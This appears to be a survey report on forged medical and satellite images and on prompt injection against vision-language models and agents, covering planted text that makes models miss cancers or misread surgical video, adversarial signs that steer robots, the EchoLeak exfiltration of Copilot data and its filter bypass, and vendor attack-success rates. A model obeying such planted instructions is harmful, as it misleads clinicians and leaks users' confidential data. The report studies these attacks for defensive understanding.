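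Part of the gain may be specific to these datasets. When the researchers removed the component that encodes each slice's position in the scan, the average fell to 86.7. They think this component helped because alterations are more likely at certain heights in the chest. If so, it captures where forgeries tend to be in these datasets, and a forgery in a real patient's scan might be elsewhere.

The map of suspected regions was less reliable than the verdict. On unfamiliar generators, the map's strongest point fell inside the altered area 70.6% of the time, which could still give a radiologist a useful place to look. A version with a different attention mechanism had a slightly higher AUC, 93.5, but its maps pointed to the right place only 6% of the time.

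Removed nodules are especially hard for some methods to detect. Pontorno and colleagues note that an earlier detector, Back-in-Time Diffusion, works well on added nodules but has trouble with removals because the replacement tissue is statistically close to healthy tissue.

### MedForge and its later results

In *MedForge*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) assembled a larger collection of edits, this time to two-dimensional images. It includes 30,000 real chest X-rays, brain MRI images and retinal photographs. Ten image-editing models produced 30,000 images with added disease and 30,000 with disease removed. The edits covered 4% to 6% of the picture on average, depending on the type of image. The detector is a vision-language model (a language model that also reads images) that marks a suspicious region before writing an explanation and a verdict.

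The detector was 99.2% accurate when it was trained on all ten editors, and its accuracy was almost the same for added and removed disease. When the researchers left four editors out of the training, its accuracy fell to 93.9%, compared with 85.6% for the next best detector. But the test set still included the six editors it had trained on. If accuracy on those six stayed at 99.2%, accuracy on the four new ones must have been about 87%. The detector's false alarm rate also rose, from under 1% to 7%.

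That estimate makes the gap with CTForensics smaller than it appears from the headline scores. CTForensics was the harder test in one respect, because its detectors were trained on images from one generator and tested on images from nine others. However, eight of its ten generators produced whole slices. On the two that altered only a tumour region, accuracy was 90% and 91%. The images are too different to rank the detectors, but both seem to misclassify roughly one image in ten when an unfamiliar generator has made a local change.

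Chen and colleagues also tested their detector on four outside datasets, where it scored between 91% and 99.6%. Two detectors designed for ordinary AI-generated images scored about 50%, while Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose model, scored between 71% and 91%. The 99.6% is the least impressive of the Chen detector's scores, because two of the MedForge researchers had built the dataset it came from.

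In September 2026, the same two researchers, Chen and Feng, reported much worse figures in *MedForge-RSI*, which tested the detector under what they call deployment conditions. It still caught 99% of fakes, but it also flagged 40% of authentic scans. It scored 77% on an unfamiliar family of generators and 59% on images distorted by resizing, printing and recompression. The original false alarm rate of under 1% is therefore a poor guide to how the detector would behave in a hospital.

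Chen and Feng improved the detector without retraining it. They added software that stores lessons from the detector's mistakes, along with small measuring tools that the model writes. The software keeps only changes that pass a test on separate images. After 20 rounds, accuracy rose from 76.5% to 87.9% on undistorted images and from 59.0% to 70.5% on distorted ones. Each round used 40 new images already labelled as real or forged, and few hospitals would have confirmed forgeries to supply.

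### Other scanners, copied images and rare forgeries

A detector that has learned the noise of certain scanners may treat scans from any unfamiliar scanner as suspicious. Raciti and colleagues tested this with 120 real scans from three scanner models absent from their training data, and accuracy fell from above 99% to 93% at best. HexMIL has not been tested this way. M3DSynth and the CT-GAN forgeries both derive from one public collection of lung scans, and Pontorno and colleagues acknowledge they still need to try data from other centres.

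The evidence on copying and compression is mixed. Li, Tan and colleagues blurred, cropped, compressed and added noise to their CT slices, and their detector lost about one percentage point on average, a far smaller loss than MedForge's. But their test was mild, because each image had only a 50% chance of receiving a given distortion and the detector had already trained on blurred and compressed images.

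Forgeries were also far more common in all these experiments than they would be in a hospital. They made up half the images in the *Radiology* study and CTForensics, two-thirds in MedForge and 80% in the study by Wang and colleagues.

The experiments also did not include an adaptive attacker. Chen and colleagues have released the MedForge detector publicly and warn that forgers could use it to improve their techniques.

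## Planted text in images and documents read by language models

An attacker may only need to write a sentence on a medical scan to mislead a vision-language model that reads it, rather than forge tissue realistic enough to pass as the patient's own. The model may then report a healthy organ even though the tumour is still plainly visible. Assistants that read email and robots that read signs have the same weakness.

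### Why models confuse data with instructions

A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When an employee asks an assistant about a project, the software may search the company's emails and files and paste the relevant ones into the prompt, beside the developer's instructions and the employee's question. The model then predicts what text should come next. Developers can label the parts of the prompt and train the model to respect the labels, which makes it tend to do so but doesn't guarantee it.

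SQL injection, the similar weakness in databases, has a good remedy: a program can fix the command in advance and send the user's input separately, so that the database never executes the input. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that language models lack an equivalent because ordinary language has no strict format, so software can't check it as rigorously as an entry in a form.

Images pass through the same bottleneck. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write a vision-language model's output *y* as

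*y* = *f*ₗ(*f*ᵥ(*I*), *f*ₜ(*p*)).

The function *f*ᵥ converts the image *I* into numbers, *f*ₜ does the same for the written prompt *p*, and the language model *f*ₗ combines the two. Both sets of numbers lie in the same space, so words in a photograph can influence the answer in much the same way as words the user typed.

Planted text can contain false claims as well as commands, so a model that refused every command it found in a document could still be misled by it. Developers also can't train models to disregard text in their surroundings, because a driving system has to obey real stop signs and an assistant asked to handle someone's email has to act on what the emails say. A legitimate instruction differs from a planted one in who wrote it and with what authority, which a model often can't determine from the words alone.

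### Cancer images with planted text

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested whether planted text could make models overlook cancer. They collected images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers that were easy to see. There were three images of each of six types: CT, MRI and ultrasound scans of the liver, photographs of melanomas, endoscopy images, and microscope images of stained tissue. They asked each model to describe the image, with and without planted text telling it to ignore the disease. They put the text either in the accompanying message or in the image.

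The models were Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Reka Core, all from 2024. The team excluded Gemini 1.5, whose safety restrictions prevented it from reading radiology images. A physician graded the answers and counted a cancer as missed only if the model failed to report it. An answer that mentioned an instruction to ignore the disease did not count as a miss.

| Model | Cancers missed, no planted text | Cancers missed, planted text |
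|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Clusmann and colleagues define the attack's success rate as the difference between the two columns. This rate is lower for Reka Core (51%) than for GPT-4o (67%) because Reka Core missed more cancers unaided, which left fewer for the attack to hide. Assuming planted text never helped a model to find a cancer, it hid about 86% of the cancers that GPT-4o would otherwise have reported, and the same share for Reka Core. For the two Claude models the share was about half.

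Text too faint for a person to notice easily worked about as well as clear text on GPT-4o and Reka Core. It did much less to the Claude models, possibly because they could not read it. Claude 3 Opus missed only 14% of cancers when the text was faint, which is fewer than it missed with no planted text at all. That is a reminder of how noisy results from 18 patients can be, even when the researchers repeat every query three times. (The number of attacks is also a little uncertain. The abstract gives 594, while the counts for the four models add up to 509.)

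Every image showed a cancer, so the experiment could not test whether planted text would also make a model report cancer in a healthy patient, or penalise a model for false alarms.

The attacker in this study must change an image before the model reads it, perhaps while it is being sent from an outside clinic or to the company that runs the model, but needs no access to the model and no skill at forging tissue. The attack is weaker than CT-GAN's in one respect, because a radiologist would still see the cancer in these images, whereas CT-GAN can erase a tumour from the scan. Human review is therefore a useful check, provided that someone looks at the image and has not already accepted the model's conclusion.

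A second model is a much poorer check. Clusmann and colleagues gave another copy of each model the image and the first answer, and told it to search for malicious content. They also tried reminding the models to behave ethically, and combining the two measures. None of this worked for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. The ethical reminder reduced the attack's success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%. It isn't surprising that the supervising copy failed, since it read the same planted text and had the same weakness.

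### Surgical video

In July 2026 a team that included two of the same researchers published a larger test on video, *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026). It used 100 short clips, most of them 30 seconds long, and eight tasks. The models had to spot sponges, needles and specimen bags inside the patient, detect bleeding and polyps, recognise the stage of an operation, and rate the surgeon's skill. They also had to judge whether the surgeon had exposed the anatomy well enough to cut safely during a gallbladder removal.

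The planted text was mainly false evidence, a statement that contradicted what the clip showed. The researchers put it in the written prompt or in an overlay on the video and varied how long the overlay lasted. They ran every test three times. The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over all tasks.

| Model | No planted text | Text in the prompt | Overlay on a single frame | Overlay throughout |
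|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.71–0.73 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.57–0.61 | 0.22 |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.39–0.59 | 0.16 |
| GPT-o4-mini-high | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.39–0.44 | 0.24 |

A false statement in the prompt seems to come from the person asking the question, and a model has some reason to rely on its user's account of an operation. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fall from 0.80 to 0.45 therefore partly reflects misplaced reliance on the user. The overlay is a clearer case of tampering with evidence. A prolonged overlay reduced GPT-o4-mini-high from 0.65 to 0.24, although the bleeding or the needle was visible throughout. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most resistant to the overlay, and its answers occasionally warned that the text did not match the video.

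In the main experiment, the clips for the five detection tasks always contained the object or condition in question, as in the cancer study. Zhang and colleagues addressed this with a smaller test of ten clips that showed bleeding and ten that did not. Planted text that falsely reported bleeding was about as effective as text that falsely denied it, so an attacker could use the method to cause false alarms as well as to suppress real ones. On the clips without bleeding, the false reports reduced Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.03 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.90 to 0.67.

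To attack a real operation this way, someone would have to intercept the video between the endoscope and the model, or compromise the equipment that connects them. Staff might notice an obvious overlay, so the researchers also tried less conspicuous ones. These were generally weaker, though one misled GPT-o4-mini-high as often as the obvious version did. Zhang and colleagues conclude that having people watch the display is not a sufficient safeguard. That seems right if the aim is to spot the text, but a surgeon can still see blood, so the danger is probably greatest in tasks that staff have stopped checking themselves, such as counting sponges.

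### Errors before the verdict

A model might identify the blood correctly and then follow the planted text, or it might describe the scene wrongly from the start. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues took the ten clips that showed bleeding and had the models assess the colour, flow, source and amount of any blood before giving a verdict. Without an overlay, both Gemini models got every observation right in every clip.

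With the overlay, the models made errors in their observations as well as their verdicts. GPT-o4-mini-high's accuracy fell from 73% to 37% on flow and from 73% to 33% on amount. All the models had the most trouble with flow and amount, while colour was less affected. The researchers infer that planted text disrupts the model's perception, not only its final decision.

The data do not fully support the inference. A model's written reasoning is not a reliable record of its internal processing, and a model that was already likely to answer "no bleeding" might write observations that fit that answer. Whichever explanation is right, the finding weakens one of the defences that Zhang and colleagues suggest, raising an alert when a model's observations conflict with its verdict, because the alert would miss cases in which the planted text had corrupted both.

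Reasoning step by step did not reliably protect the models either. Under the overlay, it raised Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy from 42% to 67% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 57% to 70%, but it lowered GPT-o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37% and left Gemini 2.5 Pro's at 77%. These differences are uncertain because each model gave at most 30 answers, on only ten clips. The decline in GPT-o4-mini-high amounts to about four answers.

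All four models date from 2024 and 2025, and none has approval for clinical use. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that there is little evidence about how often anyone attempts such attacks. The studies show that models from that period gave written words too much weight relative to visible evidence, but not how current models would perform.

### EchoLeak

Software agents can act by themselves, whereas a misread scan does harm only if a doctor acts on it. Many agents also read material that anyone can send. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office programs, could read an employee's emails and any files the employee could open. In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot that let an outsider steal confidential information by sending one email.

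The employee did not have to click on anything. When they later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the email along with internal documents and follow the instructions hidden in the email. Its reply then passed confidential information to a server the attacker controlled. Microsoft's protections included a classifier intended to detect planted instructions and a filter on Copilot's output, but the researchers bypassed each of them.

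Aim reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025. The details became public on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first real-world exploit of its kind. "Real-world" here means that the product was in use, and more than 10,000 businesses were using it by mid-2024. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a victim.

The attacker in the hospital studies needs access to an image somewhere along its route, but in the Copilot attack an employee's email address was enough. The planted text had to get past automatic filters, but the employee might never read it. Copilot could read outsiders' messages, open private files and produce replies that contacted other servers. Each ability was useful, but the combination made the damage possible. Some agent designs therefore concentrate on limiting what a misled model can do.

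### Robots and vehicles that read signs

Some experimental robots use a vision-language model to choose their next action. The model takes in camera images and outputs a short written command, such as "stop", which ordinary control software carries out. Burbano and colleagues tested whether a printed sign could change that command. They assumed an attacker who can put a sign where the camera will see it but cannot touch the robot or break into its computers. The attacker also knows the robot's task and standing instructions, and can test signs on the model beforehand. The attack would be much harder for a passer-by without that knowledge and access.

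A sign bearing a command does not always work. In some of the team's early trials, a model ignored the sign and correctly stopped for pedestrians. The researchers then used an automated search to find signs that worked, and tested them on images not used in the search. The tasks were choosing where a drone should land, making driving decisions and identifying a particular car from the air. With these signs, GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer in 71% to 91% of cases, depending on the task, and InternVL, a smaller open model, did so in 51% to 67%. Without a sign, GPT-4o gave that answer at most 2% of the time, but InternVL gave it 15% to 33% of the time, so some of the answers counted as successful attacks on InternVL were ordinary mistakes.

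In a flight simulator, a drone always chose a clear rooftop over one covered in debris until researchers added a sign. It then went to the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs.

They also tested printed signs on a small robotic car with another vehicle directly in front of it, where the right command was to stop. GPT-4o gave the command to go forward in 4% of cases without a sign, and in 88% and 92% of cases in the two arrangements with one. InternVL's rate rose from 17% to 54% and 42%. These rates appear to count the models' commands for photographs from the car's camera, not collisions. The baseline had no sign rather than a harmless one, so the figures alone don't separate the effect of the words from that of an extra object in view.

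GPT-4o's explanation mentioned the vehicle ahead and the risk of a collision, but described the sign as "suggesting it is safe to move forward". The sign was written as a command, but it also served as false evidence that moving was safe. Unlike in the surgical study, the model described the hazard correctly and then disregarded it. A monitor that compared the model's observations with its decision might well have caught this failure.

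Burbano and colleagues think their signs worked more consistently on GPT-4o because it reads text better. If so, reading text better can make a model more vulnerable, as the faint text in the cancer images also suggested. An ordinary road-sign classifier has a narrower weakness, since an altered sign can make it choose the wrong label but cannot give it instructions. The experiments used general-purpose models and did not test any commercial driverless car.

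### Success rates on 2026 models

Developers now test models for prompt injection before release, and some publish the results in a system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's figures are the most detailed. The table below combines results from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and from VentureBeat's reports on the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6 and, later, on Opus 4.8. Gray Swan is a security firm that runs its own tests.

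| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, safeguards on | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Web browser, no safeguards | 1 | 31.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | Web browser, safeguards on | 1 | 0.5% |
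| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan general test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | Web browser | 129 scenarios | 0% |

A single success rate means little without the setting, the safeguards and the number of attempts. The same model, Opus 4.6, resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment and failed most of the time against a persistent attacker when it was operating a graphical interface. Persistence matters because one success may be all that an attacker needs. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

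1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

For Opus 4.5, where *p* is 4.7%, this gives 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured rates were lower, at 33.6% and 63%. The model therefore seems to have resisted some attacks however often the attacker tried, while others succeeded after enough attempts.

Attack success rates are comparable between models only when they come from the same test. Anthropic reported a rate of 8.0% for Opus 4.5 without safeguards on an earlier browser test, while the newer Opus 4.8 had a rate of 31.5% on a later test that probably used stronger attacks. On that later test, the rate was 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6 and 5.9% for Mythos Preview, which was not on public sale.

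Differences between tests may also explain a disagreement about Mythos 5, which followed in June 2026. Anthropic reported that it had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. The Norwegian institute Simula concluded in its *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that a reassuring headline obscured this. Anthropic's summary put Mythos 5 between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on tests of coding and computer use, so it did fall behind one predecessor there.

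Opus 5's results, from July 2026, were the strongest in the table. No attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, but this is statistically compatible with a true success rate of about 2% in similar scenarios, and it is weaker evidence about kinds of attack the testers did not include. The 2.0% success rate on Gray Swan's test is low for one target but could matter at scale. If it held across 10,000 companies using the same assistant, an attacker who tried 15 times at each would get into about 200. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

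Other developers' models are harder to compare. In the benchmark that included Opus 4.5, attack rates for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 were as high as 92%, but both companies have since released newer models. According to VentureBeat, the April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 covered only attacks through connectors, which link the model to other services, and used attacks already known to OpenAI. An adaptive attacker could devise new ones.

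Anthropic has also released newer models since Opus 5. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a September 2026 commentary on the system card for those models, finds that resistance to prompt injection improved again, but it describes a relative weakness in Mythos 5.1, a readiness to accept claims of authorization that it cannot verify. That is closer to believing false evidence than to obeying a hidden command. The browser tests mainly measure whether an attacker can hijack an agent's actions, so a score near zero does not show that the same model would disbelieve a false statement printed on a scan.

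## Fabricated satellite images and misled image analysis

Commercial satellite images are usually taken to order. The operator assigns a satellite to capture the place the customer requests, and the satellite sends the data to a ground station. The operator then processes the data and delivers the image, sometimes through a reseller. According to SpaceNews' *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?*, established operators also supply metadata that identify the sensor, time, exact location and chain of custody, which records the process from order to delivery.

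Vantor, one of the two major US satellite imagery operators, can deliver a picture in as little as 15 minutes, and its rival Planet Labs photographs much of the Earth every day with about 200 satellites, according to Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space*. People cannot look at all of these images, so software analyzes some of them. Ex Terra JSC's *Google Earth AI imagery Incorporated into Vantor Tensorglobe* describes how Vantor runs Google's Earth AI models inside government networks that have no outside connection, to spot changes and assess damage, among other uses.

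Most people see satellite images on Google Earth, in the news or on social media, usually without the metadata. Forging these images is much easier than tampering with scans in a hospital archive. The attack in CT-GAN required putting a device on a hospital's network, but a forger can copy a public satellite image, alter the copy and post it without access to the satellite operator's computers.

### The Tehran Times image

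The United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran struck back at US bases around the Gulf. The Tehran Times, an English-language newspaper linked to the Iranian state, then posted two satellite images on X that it said showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian drone strike. The second image showed the site in ruins. The post had more than 950,000 views by late March, according to DW's *Fact check* (2026). Chopra (2026), in *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*, reports that the picture drew millions of views as it spread in several languages.

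The "before" picture shows a US naval base in Manama, Bahrain, not a site in Qatar. Fact-checkers found it in Google's public imagery, and DW matched it to a Google Earth capture dated 10 February 2025, in which the vehicles stood in the same places. The vehicles tied the picture to that particular capture, whereas the buildings alone would have identified only the base, since they might have looked the same for years.

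Cars also showed that the second picture was fake. Chopra notes that a row of them appeared in identical positions in the Google Earth image and the manipulated one. If the "after" picture were genuine, those cars would have stayed in place for more than a year and through an attack that wrecked the site around them.

*Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* (Summers, 2026) identified buildings at the top and bottom of the "after" picture that were missing from the "before" one. Google's detection tool found SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's image generators add, and reported that Google AI had made "all or part" of the picture. Comparing the picture with the original could show which part, which the watermark could not. DW also cites ImageWhisperer, an AI-detection tool, which flagged the debris as repetitive and the damage as inconsistent with how such radars are built.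 This is the weakest evidence, and DW warns that such tools can flag genuine images.

The fake was close to the truth. Reuters published genuine images showing damage at the Bahrain base, including to the white dome visible in the Tehran Times pictures. The New York Times published pictures from Planet and Airbus that also showed damage there, though Summers notes that the details differed from those in the fake. Al-Jazeera also reported that two missiles had hit Al Udeid, the large US base in Qatar. People who concluded from the fake that Iran had damaged a US base were therefore right, even though the picture was not good evidence. Learning only that the picture was fake might have led them to conclude wrongly that the base was intact.

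The picture deceived readers, but this case is not evidence that anyone fooled a military AI system. None of these fact-checks reports that such a system processed the picture. Software that receives images directly from a satellite operator would not normally have taken in a newspaper's post. An agent that collects pictures from the web is a different kind of system and would presumably be more exposed.

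### Limits on commercial imagery

Summers published the debunking on 3 March, three days before the supply of new satellite images began to shrink. *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the journalism review CJR, reports that Planet announced a four-day hold on 6 March on new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones. Arana (2026), in *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay*, reported on 10 March that the delay had grown to two weeks. On 4 April Planet made it indefinite and backdated it to 9 March. According to Shakil (2026), Planet said the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to do the same. Vantor also restricted access, but it told CJR it was following its own policies and had received no explicit request.

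If the Tehran Times had posted its picture a month later, checkers could still have exposed it, because an old Google Earth capture was enough to find the copied cars and the watermark was in the file. But they would have struggled to find out what had happened at the base, which required new pictures from Planet and Airbus. The open-source investigator Benjamin Strick told CJR that independent checks matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, so even the two-week delay was long enough to undermine them.

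Planet said it wanted to stop adversaries from using its images to target allied forces and civilians. CJR found no evidence that Iran had used images from any US company. Sam Lair, a nonproliferation researcher, accepted the concern about targeting but argued that a two-week delay already dealt with it.

Iran released satellite images of more than a hundred strikes on sites used by the US and its partners. The Washington Post compared them with older Planet images and lower-resolution ones from Copernicus, the EU's Earth observation programme, and the comparison suggested that the Iranian images were genuine. Using these and a separate search of older Planet images, the reporters counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 US military sites, far more than anyone had publicly acknowledged. A newspaper linked to the Iranian state had earlier spread a fake image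 of similar damage, so knowing that a picture came from the Iranian side was not enough to judge whether it was real.

Some of the substitutes later became slower too. In July the EU agreed at the US's request to delay Copernicus images of the Gulf by 24 hours, according to Voice of Vienna's *EU* (2026). That month SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported that Planet was restoring access to its Middle East imagery, but the restoration was only partial, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), which summarises a New York Times opinion piece from November. Requests from one government made several of the sources needed for corroboration scarce at once, though the forger controlled none of them. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, pointed out that Chinese companies quickly offered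 images of the same places, so the limits may have hindered journalists more than armies.

Google briefly made reference satellite imagery easier to fake when, on 30 July, it added a feature to Google Earth that generated images of a selected place from a user's description. It withdrew the feature the next day. NPR reports in *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) that its reporters easily made pictures of Iran's Kharg Island on fire and of a flooded US Capitol. Google said that every generated image carried the SynthID watermark. The Federation of American Scientists objects in *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) that a casual viewer will not run a picture through a watermark checker.

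### From "deep fake geography" to current detectors

Geographers had been expecting fabricated satellite images. In 2021 Bo Zhao and colleagues published *Deep fake geography? When geospatial data encounter artificial intelligence*, an early study of such images. Their collection of 4,032 real and 4,032 fake pictures, now known as FSI, became a standard test for detectors. They made the fakes with CycleGAN, a neural network that learns to redraw one kind of image in the style of another. According to University of Washington News, the team wanted to learn how to detect such images and hoped that geographers could then offer the public something like a fact-checking service.

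Chapman, Tewkesbury and colleagues wrote in *Satellite image manipulation detection in generative AI era* (2024) that malicious manipulation of satellite images was not yet widespread, although the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had acknowledged it.

Detectors now identify Zhao's fakes almost perfectly, but this accuracy did not carry over to a new collection of images. In *GDD*, Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on FSI. The detectors averaged 98% to 100% across real and fake pictures on other FSI images, but scored between 45% and 64% on the new collection, also called GDD, where guessing would score 50%.

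One reason is that the older fakes are easy to spot. *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset* (Arndt, Varshney and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same laboratory, reports blur, warped features and even website logos in the existing collections. This also affects how to interpret the results in *Deepfake Geography* (Yerzhanuly, 2025), which reports 95.11% accuracy for one type of neural network and 87.02% for another. Yerzhanuly trained and tested both on FSI and DM-AER, another older collection, so the scores measure how well the networks recognised more fakes from generators already represented in their training data.

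GDD draws its real images from six sources and its wholly generated ones from eight generators. Arndt and colleagues retrained the detectors on part of GDD and tested them three times. The first test used familiar sources and generators, the second used new generators, and the third used new generators and new sources of real images. The false alarm rates below are calculated from the published accuracy on real images.

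| Detector | Accuracy, all familiar | Accuracy, new generators | Accuracy, new generators and sources | False alarms, all familiar | False alarms, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 99% | 89% | 81% | 1% | 18% |
| DINOv3-sup | 99% | 85% | 82% | 1% | 7% |
| Co-Spy | 95% | 86% | 69% | 10% | 46% |
| SimLBR | 94% | 85% | 79% | 7% | 21% |
| UnivFD | 65% | 63% | 70% | 45% | 32% |

New generators lowered the accuracy of the first four detectors by about 10 percentage points, mostly because the detectors missed more fakes. New sources of real images lowered accuracy further. Each detector caught the same share of fakes in the second and third tests, so this further drop came entirely from false alarms. Co-Spy flagged nearly half the real pictures from unfamiliar sources as fake. Images from an unfamiliar satellite can mislead a detector, much as images from an unfamiliar hospital scanner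 can, because sensors and processing differ between companies.

Suppose a newsroom used DINOv3-sup, which had the fewest false alarms in the third test, to check 1,000 unfamiliar pictures, 20 of them fake. At the measured rates, it would catch about 14 of the fakes but also flag about 69 real pictures, so roughly five out of six flagged pictures would be real.

Arndt and colleagues also tested whether software could find the altered part of a picture. They measured this with the F1 score, which is high only when the software finds most of the altered pixels and flags few unaltered ones. The program TruFor scored 0.95 on the collection it had trained on and 0.27 on GDD. After training on GDD it scored 0.80, but it still had difficulty with pictures that a generator had redrawn entirely while changing one area. The Tehran Times picture may be of this kind, since it differed from the original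 well away from the supposed blast. The row of parked cars was a better clue than any that these programs use, but it helped only because someone had found the original.

### Patterns meant to mislead aerial detectors

Forgery detectors don't help when the scene itself has been tampered with. Researchers have tested whether patterns placed on or near objects can mislead the models that analyze overhead images.

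The early work used only digital images. Czaja, Fendley and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial examples in remote sensing*, studied digital changes to satellite images when a classifier could view the same place several times. They designed the experiments around a physical attacker's constraints but placed nothing on the ground. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) found that several studies of patterned patches had still shown an effect only in digital images.

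In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) designed patterns to reduce a detector's response to cars, had them made, and installed them on or near real cars. The patterns significantly reduced the detector's ability to find the cars in overhead images. The experiment showed that such patterns can still work after being printed and photographed, at least against a detector chosen by their designers. The attacker needed physical access to the cars and a way to develop the pattern in advance, but did not need to touch the camera or the computer running the detector.

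Du and colleagues consider satellites a harder target than other overhead cameras because of the distance, and because lighting, weather and the seasons change how a pattern looks. Resolution limits the attack too. If each pixel covers a square of ground *d* metres wide, an object of length *a* and width *b* covers about

*ab* / *d*²

pixels. The satellite pictures in one widely used research collection have pixels between 0.31 and 1 metre wide. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide would cover about 84 pixels in the sharpest of these pictures and only 8 in the coarsest. Detail smaller than a pixel blurs into its surroundings, so most of a finely printed pattern would never reach the model.

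The viewing angle also matters. A flat pattern seen at an angle *θ* from directly overhead appears shortened in one direction to cos *θ* of its length, which is 71% at 45 degrees. The owner of the cars usually can't choose when a satellite will pass or its viewing angle. An analyst might also notice a strange printed panel on a vehicle even if the detector missed it.

There is still little evidence from outside the laboratory. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) compares patterns designed on a computer with their effect in real aerial photographs, and describes the question as relatively underexplored. Most tests of physical patterns have used cameras on the ground, including those on driverless cars, which are much closer to the objects they record.

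### Wartime decoys

Armies can use decoys to deceive overhead cameras without knowing anything about neural networks. Scientific American reports that Russia and Ukraine have used fake equipment, such as inflatable and wooden tanks, to fool sensors, and that Russia has painted exact silhouettes of its bombers onto runways.

This is evidence that armies use decoys, but not that the decoys have misled an AI model. The article includes no test in which a model mistook a painted bomber for a real one, and no count of attacks on decoys. A detector trained on ordinary overhead photographs might well make that mistake, since an aircraft seen from above is largely an outline. But an army might also paint silhouettes to confuse a human analyst or a drone pilot, and if an enemy attacked one, an outsider would rarely know whether a person or a program had made the error.

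A fabricated satellite image from March 2026 supposedly showed a decoy in Iran, a painted aircraft that US and Israeli jets had attacked while the real planes were elsewhere. Chopra reports that the coordinates printed on the image were gibberish and that AFP, the French news agency, found Google's watermark in it. Fact Crescendo's *Iran Did Not Confirm Painted Aircraft Decoys in Viral “Satellite” Images* also found no truth in the claim that Iran had confirmed the trick.

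### Checks for satellite images

The best check on a suspect satellite image is usually another picture of the same place. After militants attacked the airport in Niamey, Niger, on 29 January 2026, an image circulated that seemed to show it on fire. Vantor's GeoEye-1 satellite had photographed the airport that day. By comparing features on the ground, Vantor found that the smoke and fires were AI-generated and that the image showed a different airport, according to SpaceNews. This check works against altered, wholly invented and mislabeled images, but only if someone took a second picture at about the right time and will release it.

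Checking the satellite's orbit is an easier test. Anyone can use published orbital data to calculate where a satellite was at a given moment. If it was over another continent when it supposedly took the picture, the picture is mislabeled. The picture could still be fake even if the satellite was in the right place. The test also requires the satellite's name and the time of the picture, which a screenshot on social media may lack.

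Knowing what the sensor can record helps too. On the first day of the Iran war, an account on X posted a colour image of a ship burning at Iran's Konarak naval base. Vantor had released a very similar picture of the burning ship earlier that day, taken by WorldView-1, which photographs only in black and white. Vantor concluded that someone had used AI to colour its picture. SpaceNews attributes the post to MizarVision, a Chinese company, but DW reports that MizarVision does not post on X and has disowned the accounts there that use its name.

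Shadows provide a test that needs no second picture. On level ground, an object of height *h* casts a shadow of length

*L* = *h* / tan *α*,

where *α* is the angle of the sun above the horizon. A mast 10 metres tall casts a shadow of 10 metres when the sun is at 45 degrees and about 17 metres when it is at 30 degrees. An analyst who knows the place, date and time can calculate the sun's position and check the length and direction of the shadows. An added building may fail this test, and so may a painted aircraft, because it has no height. However, a forger who alters a real photograph keeps its real shadows, so most of the picture will pass if the forger also gives the original date and time. A false date is easier to catch.

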